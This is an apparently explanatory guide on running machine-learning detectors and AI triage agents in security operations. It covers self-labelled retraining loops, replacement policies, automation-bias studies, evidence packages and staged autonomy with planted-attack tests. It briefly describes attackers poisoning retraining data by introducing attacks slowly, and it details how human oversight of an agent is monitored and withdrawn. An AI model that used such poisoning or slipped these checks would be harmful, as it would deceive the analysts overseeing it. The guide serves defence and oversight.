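A model that retrains on its own verdicts can make its errors permanent. Suppose a new malware family has 100 files in its first week, and the detector flags 10 and passes 90. If those verdicts become training labels, the next version trains on 90 files labeled harmless and 10 labeled malicious. It may flag only two of the next 100. The family now gets confidently low scores, so the detector looks more certain than before, and it would appear to improve when measured against its own labels.

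Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Kan and others in which a self-updating malware detector got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. Retraining only on the most confident verdicts doesn't solve the problem, since there were many confident errors in the AURORA tests. An attacker can deliberately worsen the problem by introducing an attack slowly, so that each version of the detector accepts a little more of it as normal.

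Triage agents can do the same thing less visibly. When an agent closes an alert, the ticketing system may record it as "benign", and a developer may later export those tickets as training data. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, warns that such records are also biased because teams tend to label only the obvious incidents. It recommends tracking where each label came from and never letting the system retrain without review. Every label therefore needs a field recording who or what assigned it, and labels that only the model assigned should stay out of the training set.

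### Resetting a threshold or retraining

Before changing the model, the team should check that its inputs still work. A renamed log field can look exactly like a shift in traffic, and the solution is to repair the field.

If the inputs are sound, the right fix depends on whether the model still ranks attacks above harmless items. In the earlier example, attack scores fell to around 0.3 while harmless items stayed near 0.05, so lowering the threshold to 0.2 would restore detection within minutes. A new threshold is also enough when only the base rate or the consequences of errors have changed. But if the new attacks also score 0.05, any threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everything, so the model needs new training data or features.

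An analyst can set a new threshold using a small labelled sample. The insurer allows 210 false alarms in a week of 1.4 million attachments, so she sorts the week's attachments by score and works down from the top until she has counted 210 harmless ones. The score she has reached is the new threshold. At the normal detection rate, she would also pass about 266 malicious attachments, and she has already reviewed most of the list because the filter held those messages. This fixes the false-positive rate, but she has to run the planted tests again to find out whether the new threshold still catches attacks.

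### When a retrained model may take over

A retrained model may be worse than the one it would replace. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared three policies: always replace the current model, replace it if the new one does at least as well on a small labelled sample (32 flows in the main experiments), or replace it only if the new one does better. They used three public collections of network traffic, ran every policy on the same streams and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless traffic that the model passes.

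The table gives some of their results as changes in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never replacing the model. The first three rows use the 2017 Canadian collection and the last uses the Australian one.

| Situation | Always replace | Replace if at least as good | Replace only if better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic unchanged, new model has a quarter of the data | −1.70 | −0.73 | −0.03 |
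| Traffic unchanged, both models have equal data | +0.19 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Trained on Wednesday, replayed on Friday | +35.3 | +27.6 | +28.8 |
| Trained on the first 20%, replayed on the rest | +8.4 | +9.9 | +11.1 |

The check helped most when the new model had less data than the old one and there was nothing new to learn. When both models had equal data, it gave no clear benefit on average. On Friday's traffic, the old model had fallen to 51.8%, little better than guessing, and the check lowered performance by several points because it delayed or blocked replacements that would have helped.

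In an early version of the experiment, always replacing the model lost about 5 points on the third collection because every new model had to use the old model's scaling of the features, which no longer suited the traffic. When each new model computed its own scaling, the loss became a gain of 1 point. Giving the new models about four times as much data added another 0.4 to 1.7 points under gradually changing traffic, mostly through fewer false alarms. In 13 replays of traffic in its real order, always replacing the model never did worse than keeping the old one.

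A team should therefore rebuild the whole pipeline when it retrains, give the new model as much data as the old one had, and keep the old version ready. The team must deliberately include attacks in the sample used for the check. If 1% of traffic is malicious, about seven in ten random samples of 32 flows contain no attack, and in the study the check's protection disappeared at that level. An average can also hide that the new model no longer detects one old attack family, so the model should pass the check on each family of planted attacks separately before it goes into a staged release.

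A buyer cannot tell from this how well such a detector would work in practice. On two of the three collections, the models wrongly flagged 27% to 31% of harmless traffic in the drift tests. The experiments also assume that nobody tampers with the traffic used for retraining, which is optimistic in cybersecurity.

### Studies of people working with AI

Every safeguard so far relies on a person noticing when the system is wrong. But people often accept automated answers too readily, a habit called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI.

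Automation bias may depend on whether people have a stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they neither knew nor cared about. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence was much weaker where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias.

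Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people sort simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some participants checked its work less and less during the session. Others saw an early mistake and kept overruling the tool even after it improved. Assertive wording made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whatever its quality. The study is weak evidence, though. The paper's description of the participants doesn't include how many there were, and not all of them were professional analysts. The paper also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet it compares people who saw an early error with people who did not, so it is hard to tell how the two groups differed.

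Under-use is at least as visible in real security centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organisation who could ask GPT-4 questions. They asked 3,090, or about seven per analyst per month, and 41% of their interactions were one-off conversations. The most common uses were understanding and writing commands (31%) and writing and editing text (22%). These are sensible uses of a new tool, but the figures don't show whether investigations improved. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed tool that explained its model's verdicts, and reports that analysts made little use of it and were no more accurate with it.

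In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), however, people working with a language model raised fewer false alarms on phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions than they did alone.

The evidence on loss of practice comes from outside security. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews an observational study by Budzyń and others of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After they began using AI routinely, the share of unaided colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and that other measures of skill did not clearly fall. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the code less well, were worse at finding faults in it, and were not significantly faster.

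These are small studies of other jobs, and security research offers little comparable evidence. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 people, and the other practitioner studies for which it lists a number of participants had between 6 and 21. Still, the precaution takes little extra time, because the team needs the 50 daily audits anyway. If ten analysts share them and work without the agent's help, each gets 25 minutes of practice a day.

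### What an escalated case must contain

A person can check a case only if it contains more than the agent's conclusion. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* proposes an "evidence package" with the reasons for a verdict, its uncertainty, the sources behind it, checks for the analyst to make and the likely effects of any action. For the sign-ins from Lisbon and Singapore, a usable package would include:

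- the original alert and links to the raw sign-in records, so that the analyst need not rely on a summary
- the searches the agent ran, with their time ranges, and a clear mark on any that failed or found nothing
- the strongest evidence on each side, for example that the password was correct but the device was new
- one quick check that could overturn the verdict, such as whether the company's remote-access network has an exit in Singapore
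- the version of the model and the time of the newest log it saw
- anything the system has already done, such as ending a session, and how to undo it
- the time by which someone must decide, and what happens if nobody does

The case should present the evidence before the verdict and use plain wording, given what Malamas and Koutras found about tone. Disagreeing should take no more clicks than agreeing. Judging by the experiment with 2,784 people, an analyst at the end of a long shift will probably accept the verdict if accepting takes one button and objecting means filling in a form.

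### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 security experts, most of them senior managers, about how much they would let AI do alone. The experts weighed how well the task suited a machine, how urgent it was, how far they trusted the system, how often it erred, how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone could reverse it. When an attack would be damaging and the response was reversible, some preferred that the AI act too soon and a person undo the response later.

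They also expected to supervise less as they gained good experience with a system. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who first verified everything from an assistant called CyberAlly by hand, then stepped in only when necessary as it proved accurate. Granting autonomy this way is natural but risky, because a run of correct answers also led some of Malamas and Koutras's participants to stop checking. The team should decide in advance what evidence it requires before granting more autonomy. The figures below are examples for a triage agent.

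| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record verdicts that nobody sees, beside the existing process | At most 4 of 200 planted attacks wrongly closed in four weeks; a person has resolved every disagreement with the analysts | (Nothing to withdraw) |
| Advice only | Show its verdict to an analyst, who decides | The same limit for four more weeks; analysts reject at least 36 of 40 deliberately wrong recommendations | Analysts accept too many of the wrong recommendations |
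| Closing low-risk alerts | Close named types of alert that involve no server or administrator account | No real attack in 1,500 audited closures; the manual stop works in a drill | It misses seven of a week's 50 planted attacks, an audit finds a real intrusion, or logs stop arriving |
| Reversible actions | End sessions and isolate laptops, within a cap | (A person approves everything else) | It exceeds the limit on wrongful actions, or someone cannot undo one |

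An agent that wrongly closes 5% of attacks would have less than a 3% chance of passing the test of 200, while one that wrongly closes 1% would have about a 95% chance. The 1,500 clean audits support a wrong-closure rate below 0.2%. The wrong recommendations in the advice stage test the analysts, who are the only safeguard at that point. The organisers must correct any wrong recommendation that an analyst accepts.

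The team should grant autonomy separately for each type of alert. An agent may be allowed to close spam reports on its own while still on silent running for sign-in alerts. After a change of model or prompt, the agent should return to silent running until it passes the planted tests again.

Reducing the agent's autonomy should require much less evidence than increasing it. The engineer on call should be able to reduce it on suspicion, without a meeting, and the planted-test rule should do so automatically. To restore autonomy, the team finds the cause, replays recent cases through the repaired system and restarts the agent one level lower than before. This process assumes that analysts are still available to take the cases back. If the company cut the night shift when the agent began closing alerts, nobody will review cases withdrawn from the agent overnight.
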